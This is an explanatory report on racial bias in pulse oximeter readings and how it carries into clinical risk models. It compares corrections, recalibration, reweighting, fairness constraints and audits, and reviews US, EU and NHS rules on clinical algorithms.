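Laboratory results may not apply to sick patients, who move and have weak pulses and cold hands. The American College of Cardiology (2025) describes EquiOx, a hospital study that measured skin color with an instrument. The oximeters performed worse than regulatory standards allow. Their readings were too low on average, unlike those in most of the hospital studies described earlier. However, 20% of the readings were too high, and that share differed between skin-tone groups. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, so the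 estimate for them is probably the least precise.

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes an article by Lipnick, one of the researchers who studied 34 oximeters, and others. They call the draft guidelines a great step forward but warn that they could have unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refines them. One plausible consequence is that makers of cheap oximeters who can't afford a study of 150 people would leave the market or sell devices that no regulator has checked.

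### Other sensors

If the bias comes from the band of wavelengths that each light source emits, a source that emits a single wavelength, such as a laser, should remove most of it. Such a source should also help patients with light skin, because their skin contains some melanin too.

Other researchers have changed the color of the light. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, a 2022 review, cites studies of healthy adults in which sensors using red and green light estimated saturation with less error than a traditional oximeter. But melanin absorbs green light more strongly than red, so a lower average error across all volunteers is weak evidence that these sensors work in the darkest skin.

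The INSPIRE hospital study tested Masimo's SET oximeter against arterial samples. Medical Economics (2025) reports an Arms of 1.47 points in the first 50 of 502 planned patients, who covered a full range of skin tones. Comparing this result with the usual limit of 3 points favors the oximeter, because laboratory studies deliberately lower saturation to 70%, where oximeters are least accurate, and few hospital patients stay that low. The overall figure also does not show how much the error differed between skin tones.

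*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled more than 10,000 data points from nine studies and found more favorable results on that difference for the device it examined. The only statistically significant difference in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. Together with the 34-oximeter study, this suggests that some ordinary oximeters already have little average bias, and that the error depends heavily on the oximeter model.

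### Subtracting a fixed amount by race

Until hospitals replace their biased oximeters, the simplest correction is to subtract the average error for each patient's race. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) tested this on 218,000 pairs of readings from eICU, the intensive-care database. Oximeters read 2.60 points high on average in Black patients and 1.58 in white patients. But the errors varied more among Black patients: 8.1% of their readings were off by more than 10 points, compared with 4.9% for white patients.

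A constant cannot correct that extra variation. The table shows how well a single oximeter reading detects an arterial saturation below 88%. False alarms are given as a share of the pairs in which arterial saturation was 88% or higher.

| Patients | Flag readings below | Low saturation detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

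Raising the cut-off by 2 points for Black patients has the same effect as subtracting 2 points from their readings. Either change almost equalizes detection, but Black patients then get 60% more false alarms than white patients. No other constant equalizes both detection and false alarms. For Asian patients, subtracting 1 point nearly equalized both, although the database has far fewer of their readings.

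An example shows where the mistakes come from. Suppose an oximeter reads 0, 1, 3 and 8 percentage points too high in four Black patients, an average of 3. The hospital subtracts 3 from every reading and flags any result below 88%.

| Oximeter error | Reading → corrected, if true saturation is 87% | Reading → corrected, if true saturation is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 → 84 | 90 → 87 (false alarm) |
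| 1 point high | 88 → 85 | 91 → 88 |
| 3 points high | 90 → 87 | 93 → 90 |
| 8 points high | 95 → 92 (missed) | 98 → 95 |

Without the correction, the hospital would flag only one of the four patients whose true saturation is 87%. With it, the hospital would flag three, but it would miss the patient with the largest error and raise one false alarm. To catch the fourth patient, the hospital would have to subtract 8 points, and it would then flag three of the four patients at 90%.

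Patwari and colleagues suggest that the wider spread may come from the weaker light signal through dark skin, the wide range of skin tones among Americans whom others classify as Black, or both. The database does not record skin color, so they could not separate the two. Different oximeters at the 208 hospitals and the gap of up to ten minutes between paired readings could also have contributed.

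A logistic model trained with race as an input gains nothing from the subtraction, because its race term already makes the same correction.

### Three corrections for individual patients

Martins tried to correct each patient's reading instead, using the data from the experiment that compared SaO2 and SpO2 models.

- Correction 1 took the difference between SaO2 and SpO2 in the first pair of each hospital stay and added it to the later SpO2 readings.
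- Correction 2 trained XGBoost to estimate SaO2 from SpO2 and the patient's other data, using only the first pair from each stay.
- Correction 3 did the same with all the pairs.

Correction 3 brought SpO2 closest to SaO2, and correction 2 came second. Correction 1 made the readings less accurate than no correction, probably because one pair of readings contains random error as well as the patient's persistent error. Suppose the persistent part has a standard deviation of 2 points and the random part 3. An uncorrected reading then has a typical error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. Correction 1 removes the persistent part but adds the first pair's random error to the new reading's, for a total of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. Averaging several early pairs would help, but each pair requires an arterial sample.

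The corrections had mixed effects on predictions. With logistic regression, all three removed most of the significant differences from the SaO2 model in predicting death when Martins grouped records by the size of the oximeter's error. They failed for the respiratory SOFA score and only partly succeeded for a rise in the total SOFA score. All three also created new significant differences. With XGBoost, no correction had a clear advantage.

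The corrections did not help when the results were broken down by race either. In the test data, logistic regression's mortality recall for Black patients was 60.4% with SaO2, 60.0% with SpO2 and 59.4% with correction 3. Across all racial groups and tasks, correcting the readings increased the number of significant differences.

The corrections also did not help patients with hidden hypoxemia. In the training data, logistic regression identified 78.1% of the deaths in this group with SaO2 and 73.0% with SpO2, but only 70.2% to 71.4% with the corrected readings.

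Counting significant differences is a crude way to judge a correction, because a tiny change can make a result gain or lose significance. The recall figures are more informative, and they provide no evidence that the corrections made the model safer for the patients most affected by oximeter error.

### Why a more accurate input can leave predictions unequal

A correction that minimizes average error mainly fits the common cases. Suppose 100 patients have a reading of 93%. The reading is exactly right for 95 of them, but the other five have a true saturation of 83%. If nothing else in their records distinguishes the two groups, the best single estimate is the average true saturation, 92.5%. Using it cuts the root mean square error from 2.24 to 2.18 points. But the estimate is still 9.5 points too high for the five patients with hidden hypoxemia, and it is now 0.5 points too low for the other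 95.

In Martins's data, only about 3% of patients had hidden hypoxemia, and about three-quarters were white. A correction could therefore improve the overall fit while doing little for Black patients or patients with hidden hypoxemia.

Corrections 2 and 3 also give the prediction model little new information at the time of prediction. They calculate the estimate from the SpO2 and other data about the same patient, most of which the model already has. A flexible model such as XGBoost can learn a similar combination. Logistic regression can't learn curved relations unless its inputs are transformed, which may be why it gained more. An arterial sample adds information, but a hospital with a recent one could give the model the SaO2 directly.

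Even a perfect oxygen reading would leave errors in the other inputs and in the label. Removing creatinine from SOFA, for example, reduced that score's racial miscalibration without eliminating it. Correcting only one of two errors that partly cancel each other can also widen a gap between groups. Developers therefore need to check the model's predictions as well as the corrected measurement.

### A new device under an old model

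Switching to better oximeters creates a problem for models trained on readings from the old ones. In the logistic model from the section on mathematics, each extra point of saturation lowers the log-odds of death by 0.10. Suppose the old oximeters read 1.5 points high in Black patients and accurately in white patients, and the model learned to add 0.15 to the log-odds for Black patients to compensate. If the hospital switches to unbiased oximeters, a Black patient with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of 22.5%, because the model still adds the 0.15 even though the readings are now accurate.

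The correction affects a model without race differently. Suppose the two groups are the same size. Among patients with a true risk of 20%, the model originally predicts about 18.8% for Black patients and 21.2% for white patients. After the correction, it predicts 21.2% for both, so the racial difference disappears immediately. Re-estimating the intercept then removes the remaining overestimate.

Most hospitals would probably replace their oximeters gradually, ward by ward, so the same column of the record would hold readings from both old and new devices. A single new intercept would then be wrong for some patients. If the wards with the old devices had more Black patients, an analyst could mistake a difference between devices for a difference between races.

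To keep the two apart, each reading needs a record of the device's make and model, its software version, the type of sensor and where on the body it was. The software version matters because a manufacturer can change how an oximeter calculates SpO2, so two oximeters with the same name could give different readings. Under the FDA's draft, a significant change of this kind would likely need a new application, but US law exempts changes that follow a plan the agency has already cleared.

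The draft recommends that devices display a warning when the signal is poor, and the record should also keep that warning. ISO's new standard has a mandatory annex on data interfaces, and a requirement for oximeters to transmit these details would fit there.

Correcting for skin tone requires an instrument reading at the sensor site, since a forehead and a fingertip can differ. One measurement per patient might be enough for a short stay. Developers could then correct for device and pigmentation together. If a device model's average error rises by 1.2 points as the skin angle falls from 50° to −50°, they would subtract 1.2 points from readings at −50° and 0.6 at 0°, relative to a patient at 50°, whatever the patient's race. The draft asks manufacturers to estimate how average error changes with the angle, so they could publish the figure for each device model. The correction would not remove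 random error, and a figure from healthy volunteers may not fit patients with poor circulation.

Hospitals can prepare to switch oximeters without drawing extra blood. They would need blood samples to compare the new oximeter's readings with true saturation, but to keep an existing model working, they only need to know how those readings differ from the old oximeter's. They could put both sensors on different fingers of the same patient and compare the readings in a few hundred patients with a wide range of skin tones and oxygen levels. If they also stored the ratio of red to infrared light behind each SpO2, they could recalculate old readings whenever a manufacturer changed the calibration table, just as laboratories can recalculate kidney function from stored creatinine values.

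## Correcting the model and monitoring it in use

When a hospital can't correct a measurement, developers can still adjust the model that uses it. In *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) reviewed the evidence on such adjustments for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found 44 studies of strategies to reduce racial and ethnic bias, and some of the studies tested more than one.

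| Strategy | Studies |
|---|---|
| Remove an input, usually race | 24 |
| Add an input | 9 |
| Replace an input or the outcome | 5 |
| Refit the model on a different mix of patients | 4 |
| Change the statistical method | 3 |
| Use separate models or thresholds for each race | 2 |

Almost half of the studies (21) were about kidney function, so the review contains much more evidence about removing race from one equation than about any other remedy.

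Only four of the 44 studies used an algorithm to manage patients or reported what happened to them, and most of the others estimated the effects from existing data. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, a later journal version covered 63 studies, 51 of them modeling studies. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) had similar results. Of 45 articles on applications and tools, one described a remedy in clinical use, and none followed patients forward in time.

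The only randomized trial in the agency's review shows why relying on estimates is risky. It tested whether adding genetic variants to the equation for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, improved the first four weeks of treatment. Overall, the genetic version did no better than the standard one, and it controlled treatment less well in Black patients than in White patients. One likely reason is that it left out variants that matter in people of African ancestry. Tipton and colleagues cite another study in which standard equations overestimated the dose by 30% in patients of African ancestry who carried a particular variant.

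The gap in outcomes between Black and White lung transplant candidates narrowed after the 2005 introduction of the Lung Allocation Score, which ranks candidates without using race. Before then, 43.8% of Black candidates and 30.8% of White candidates died or became too sick for a transplant within three years. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other improvements in care may explain part of the change, since the study only compared the years before and after.

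### Recalibration and thresholds for each group

To recalibrate a model within groups, analysts use recent patients with known outcomes and fit the recalibration formula from the section on mathematics separately in each group. The formula is a + b × L, where L is the predicted log-odds. If oximeters make group B's predicted log-odds 0.3 too low, the fitted a for that group should be about 0.3.

Recalibration corrects a constant offset, but not the errors in ranking patients that noisy readings cause. It also can't distinguish a patient with an unrecorded diagnosis from a healthy one.

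A group-specific threshold changes which patients are flagged without changing their predicted risks. At a fixed cut-off, it can flag the same patients as recalibration. Suppose a hospital flags patients at a predicted risk of 30%, and recalibration adds 0.54 to one group's log-odds. This raises a 20% risk to 30%, so lowering that group's threshold to 20% without recalibrating would flag the same patients. Recalibration has the advantage of also correcting the risk the clinician sees.

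One classifier reads clinical notes to find patients who are misusing opioids. In 53,974 hospital stays, it missed 32% of the Black patients whom screening questions had identified as misusing opioids, but only 17% of the White patients identified the same way.

| Version | Missed, Black patients | Missed, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.3 | 32% | 17% |
| Threshold of 0.2 for Black patients | 25% | 17% |
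| Recalibrated within each group | 24% | 21% |

Tipton and colleagues overstate the result when they write that both methods eliminated the difference, because their claim rests on overlapping confidence intervals. The lower threshold left a gap of 8 percentage points. Recalibration narrowed the gap from 15 points to 3, but a third of that improvement came from missing more White patients. A lower threshold also flags more patients who are not misusing opioids, which can harm them if it makes doctors reluctant to treat their pain.

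Separate models go further by letting every input have a different weight in each group. This can correct for readings that are stretched or compressed in one group, or give noisy readings less weight. In another warfarin study, separate equations for Black and White patients predicted the right dose better than a single equation with a term for race.

### Reweighting the training data

Software trains a model by minimizing its total error across all patients. Reweighting makes some patients' errors count more. If group B makes up a tenth of the patients, giving each patient in group B a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally.

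When the offset is constant, weighting the two groups equally mostly moves the error from one group to the other. In the earlier example of an oximeter that reads 3 points too high in the smaller group (group B), equal weights would cut group B's error at a true risk of 20% from 4 percentage points to 2.3, but raise group A's from 0.5 to 2.5.

Reweighting is more useful when the model is flexible enough to fit both groups but has been fitted mostly to the larger one. It can't supply a missing diagnosis or make a noisy reading more precise.

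Tipton and colleagues describe a study that compared three remedies for bias in predicting postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. Reweighting worked best, followed by removing race from the model. Prejudice Remover, a penalty applied during training, had no significant effect.

Reweighting looked much worse in a recent test on intensive-care data from Boston. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies for a model that predicts death, using 17,883 stays for training and 4,400 for testing. The reweighted model raised almost no false alarms, but its median recall was only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other remedies. Its accuracy was still high because 89% of the test patients survived, so even a model that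 flagged nobody would be 89% accurate.

Much of that loss may come from the threshold. All the models flagged patients at a predicted risk of 50%. The reweighted model still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold would probably have flagged many of the patients whose deaths it missed. The models with high recall seem to overestimate risk. The published figures for one of them imply that only 29% of the White patients it flagged died, even though it had predicted a risk above 50% for each of them.

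The researchers corrected that model with a method of their own, retraining only its last part on equal numbers of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Among survivors on Medicare, the false alarm rate fell from about 31% to 23%, and in the other two insurance groups it fell from 23% to 18%. Recall stayed at about 80% or more. If the training data had the same mix as the test data, equal sampling would have kept only about 1,100 of the 17,883 stays, because the size of the smallest combination limits how many patients can be taken from each of the others.

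### Fairness constraints in training

Developers can also build a fairness goal into training itself. Instead of minimizing prediction error alone, the software minimizes

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where the developers choose λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one candidate model has an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.10, while another has an error of 0.32 and a gap of 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.310 and 0.322, and the software picks the more accurate model. With λ at 1, they are 0.40 and 0.34, and it picks the more equal one.

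Penalizing the gap in average error between groups can lead a model to correct a constant offset, provided its inputs reveal group membership. Penalizing unequal recall or accuracy is riskier when one group's readings are noisier, because the model may close the gap by making worse predictions for the other group.

The limited evidence is discouraging. Besides the null result for Prejudice Remover, *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Pfohl and colleagues in which penalizing unfairness during training made predictions worse within groups.

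### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Developers generally can't close every gap, so they must choose which to close. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 patients. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, so half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% die, as do a tenth of those with a predicted risk of 10%. The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or above.

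| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 50% | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths | 300 | 180 |
| Recall | 250 of 300 (83%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Survivors flagged | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |

Recall differs by 27 percentage points even though no measurement or prediction is biased. To raise group B's recall to 83%, the hospital would have to flag 500 group B patients whose risk is 10%, while leaving group A patients with the same risk unflagged. It would flag 50 more patients who die and 450 more who survive, bringing the share of group B survivors flagged to 67%.

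The conflict follows from a formula that holds for any model that flags patients:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × recall.

Here p is the share of the group with the outcome, and v is the share of flagged patients who have it. If two groups have the same v and recall but different p, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the model produces no false alarms. Chouldechova published this result in 2017.

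For treatment decisions, calibration within groups is usually the better goal if the label is accurate, because it lets clinicians treat patients with the same risk in the same way.

### When a correction moves to a new hospital

A 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, found that fairness corrections often fail to carry over to data unlike those used to develop them. One would expect this for feature bias, because a group's correction depends on the local oximeters, how often local doctors order tests and how staff write notes, which can all differ between hospitals.

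Models can fail in a new place even if they haven't been corrected for fairness. One that predicted severe bleeding after childbirth had performed well, but its AUROC was only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it on local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

Refitting within each group is harder because the groups are smaller. A hospital with records of 500 Black patients, 50 of whom died, could estimate that group's correction to the log-odds only to within about 0.3. That margin is as large as the correction needed in the earlier example, where the oximeter reads 3 points too high, so the hospital could easily miss a real offset or correct for one that is only chance.

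### When correcting for race affects men and women differently

Correcting predictions by one characteristic can create errors for groups defined by another. Suppose a model's predictions are 4 percentage points too low for Black women and accurate for everyone else. If half of the Black patients are women, analysts who recalibrate by race alone will add about 2 points to every Black patient's prediction. Predictions will then still be about 2 points too low for Black women and will be about 2 points too high for Black men.

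Al Noman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yoon and Kwak on predictions of death in intensive care. In that study, remedies aimed at race or gender alone affected results for the other characteristic, and the conclusion depended on which performance measure the researchers used.

Their own results show that an average can hide such differences. After they applied their remedy, the model flagged 80.5% of the Black patients who died. It flagged 17 of the 18 who were women on Medicare, but only 2 of the 5 who were women in the "other" insurance category. With only five deaths in that group, one more flag would have raised its rate from 40% to 60%.

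Larger groups are more informative, but their differences were smaller. Among White patients, recall ranged from 68% to 78% across four combinations of gender and insurance, a spread that chance could easily produce. In the "other" ethnicity category, the share of survivors wrongly flagged ranged from 21% to 37%, a spread that is harder to attribute to chance.

### Searching for groups with poor predictions

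Auditors usually choose in advance which groups to compare, so they can overlook problems in other groups, such as older women with low blood pressure. Neher and Wolfson propose an "unfairness tree", which searches for affected groups automatically.

The search sorts patients by one characteristic at a time. With age, for example, it compares the share of all deaths among patients below each age with those patients' share of all predicted risk. If patients under 60 have 30% of the deaths but 20% of the predicted risk, the difference is 10 percentage points. The largest difference at any age is the test statistic. The software then shuffles the data 500 times to see how large this statistic would be by chance.

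The method splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a problem, after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. It repeats this within each group, up to five levels deep, and stops where it finds no clear evidence of a problem. Neher and Wolfson applied it to six models of death after a heart attack, using data from a large trial. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance.

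Because the test compares shares, it won't detect a model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. It can also find only groups that the recorded data describe. A hospital that doesn't record skin tone might find a problem among Black patients, or on wards that use a particular oximeter, without learning that pigmentation was the cause. Any such search can flag small groups by chance, so Neher and Wolfson recommend checking whether the same groups have the same errors in new data.

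Bellibatlu and colleagues offer a set of checks to run before a hospital starts using a model. One tests whether the predictions change when the same clinical facts are recorded in a different format. In data on 99,492 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, their model passed this check easily, yet its AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients. A model can pass this check even if the recorded facts are wrong, because the check changes only their format.

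Another check moves the decision threshold and counts how many decisions change. In the worst case, up to 64% changed, using data from a 2024 health survey that had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol that year. This fits the idea that losing important inputs bunches the predictions together, so a small change in the threshold changes the decisions for many people.

### What a performance gap cannot reveal

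Suppose a model predicts 100 serious infections among 1,000 Black patients and the hospital records 120. Among White patients, the predicted and recorded numbers match. At least three problems could produce these figures.

| Problem | Example | True infections | Effect of recalibrating to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased input | Thermometers miss fevers in Black patients | 120 | Right on average, but nurses still see wrong temperatures |
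| Biased label | Staff take more blood cultures from Black patients, and contaminated samples count as infections | 100 | Predictions become too high |
| Different patients | More Black patients have an illness that the model doesn't use as an input | 120 | Right on average, but too low for those with the illness |

A search for badly served groups would flag Black patients in all three cases. The cases have identical outcomes and predictions, so no further analysis of those two columns can distinguish them. Predictions could even match outcomes when something is wrong, for instance if a biased input and a biased label both hid the same 20 infections.

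To find the cause, a hospital needs measurements from outside the model. Every few months, it could take a reference measurement from each patient in a random sample, whether or not a doctor would have ordered one. Most oximeter studies include only patients whose doctors wanted an arterial sample, and random selection avoids this problem. The hospital could include extra patients with dark skin, as long as analysts account for their higher chance of selection.

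The choice of reference measurement depends on the input being checked. An arterial sample taken at the same moment would check an oximeter, but it hurts and carries a small risk, so patients would have to consent. Other inputs are easier to check. A laboratory could measure cystatin C in blood left over from a creatinine test, and a nurse could ask patients about family history and compare their answers with the record. To check the label, staff could follow up a random sample of patients who had not been tested for infection.

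The sample need not be large if staff take the two readings together. If the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 125 patients in each group would be enough to estimate the difference in average error to within half a point. The same estimate would require about 1,500 in each group with the much larger spread in the Veterans Affairs records, where readings could be several minutes apart. Estimating how often oximeters miss dangerously low oxygen would also require more patients, because such cases are uncommon.

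Analysts could then run the model twice on the sampled patients, once with the routine reading and once with the reference. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 10% for both groups, but 12% of Black patients and 10% of White patients have the outcome. If the reference readings raise the average prediction to 10.8% for Black patients and 10.3% for White patients, the oximeter accounts for about half a point of the 2-point gap between the groups. The rest must come from other inputs, the label or differences between the patients. The split is approximate because a model trained on oximeter readings may weight them differently than it should weight arterial readings.

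### US anti-discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. As Cary and colleagues describe, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed in 2022 to apply the ban explicitly to clinical algorithms, but did not specify how hospitals should comply. The final rule, as issued in 2024, requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using these tools.

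This duty is to find out which inputs a tool uses, and it does not require anyone to check whether those inputs are accurate. Someone reviewing the inputs would find a model that uses race to correct for a biased oximeter, but might miss a model that uses the same oximeter readings without correcting them.

HHS has since narrowed another route for challenging such a model. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a rule that ends the department's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even when nobody intends it to. Measurement error is usually unintentional, so a disparate impact claim would fit it best. Because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, the change may also weaken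 enforcement of Section 1557.

### US rules on software transparency

A separate set of federal rules covers the software that stores patients' records. Since January 2025, developers seeking certification have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers must also have a process for managing those risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of demographic, social and health-status data among the required disclosures. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, which it called "model cards", to nutrition labels in a letter about plans to end the requirement.

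On October 26, 2026, the federal office that runs the certification program finalized a rule that removes both the model cards and the risk-management duty. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office cut 14 of the program's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, at the end of December, with some parts following on January 1, 2027.

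Even the full model card would not have revealed a biased oximeter, because it describes the data behind the model, which may come from other hospitals, and does not require the buyer to test its own devices. But a hospital could learn from it which patients the developers had studied and whether they had compared performance between groups, which it would otherwise have to ask about.

### Europe and the NHS

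The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a check of the inputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that it treats AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk and so requires assessment, transparency and human oversight. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 26 requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

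A developer who trained a model on oximeter readings would therefore have good reason to compare them with arterial samples. The hospital's duty is weaker, because readings can be representative of its patients and still be wrong. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted set August 2027 as their start date, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.

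In England, the current proposals are non-binding recommendations. A national commission published its advice on regulating AI in health care in September 2026. On the same day, the NHS Race and Health Observatory released a paper calling for the NHS to involve patients from diverse communities early in the development of AI, according to the observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026).

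Hospitals can also set their own requirements through contracts. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that health system leaders should demand transparency from vendors, and offers sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool. Such a clause could require the vendor to list the model's inputs and the devices that produced its training data, and to let the hospital rerun the model with reference measurements. Large health systems can insist on this more easily than small ones, for which Runquist suggests a tiered approach.
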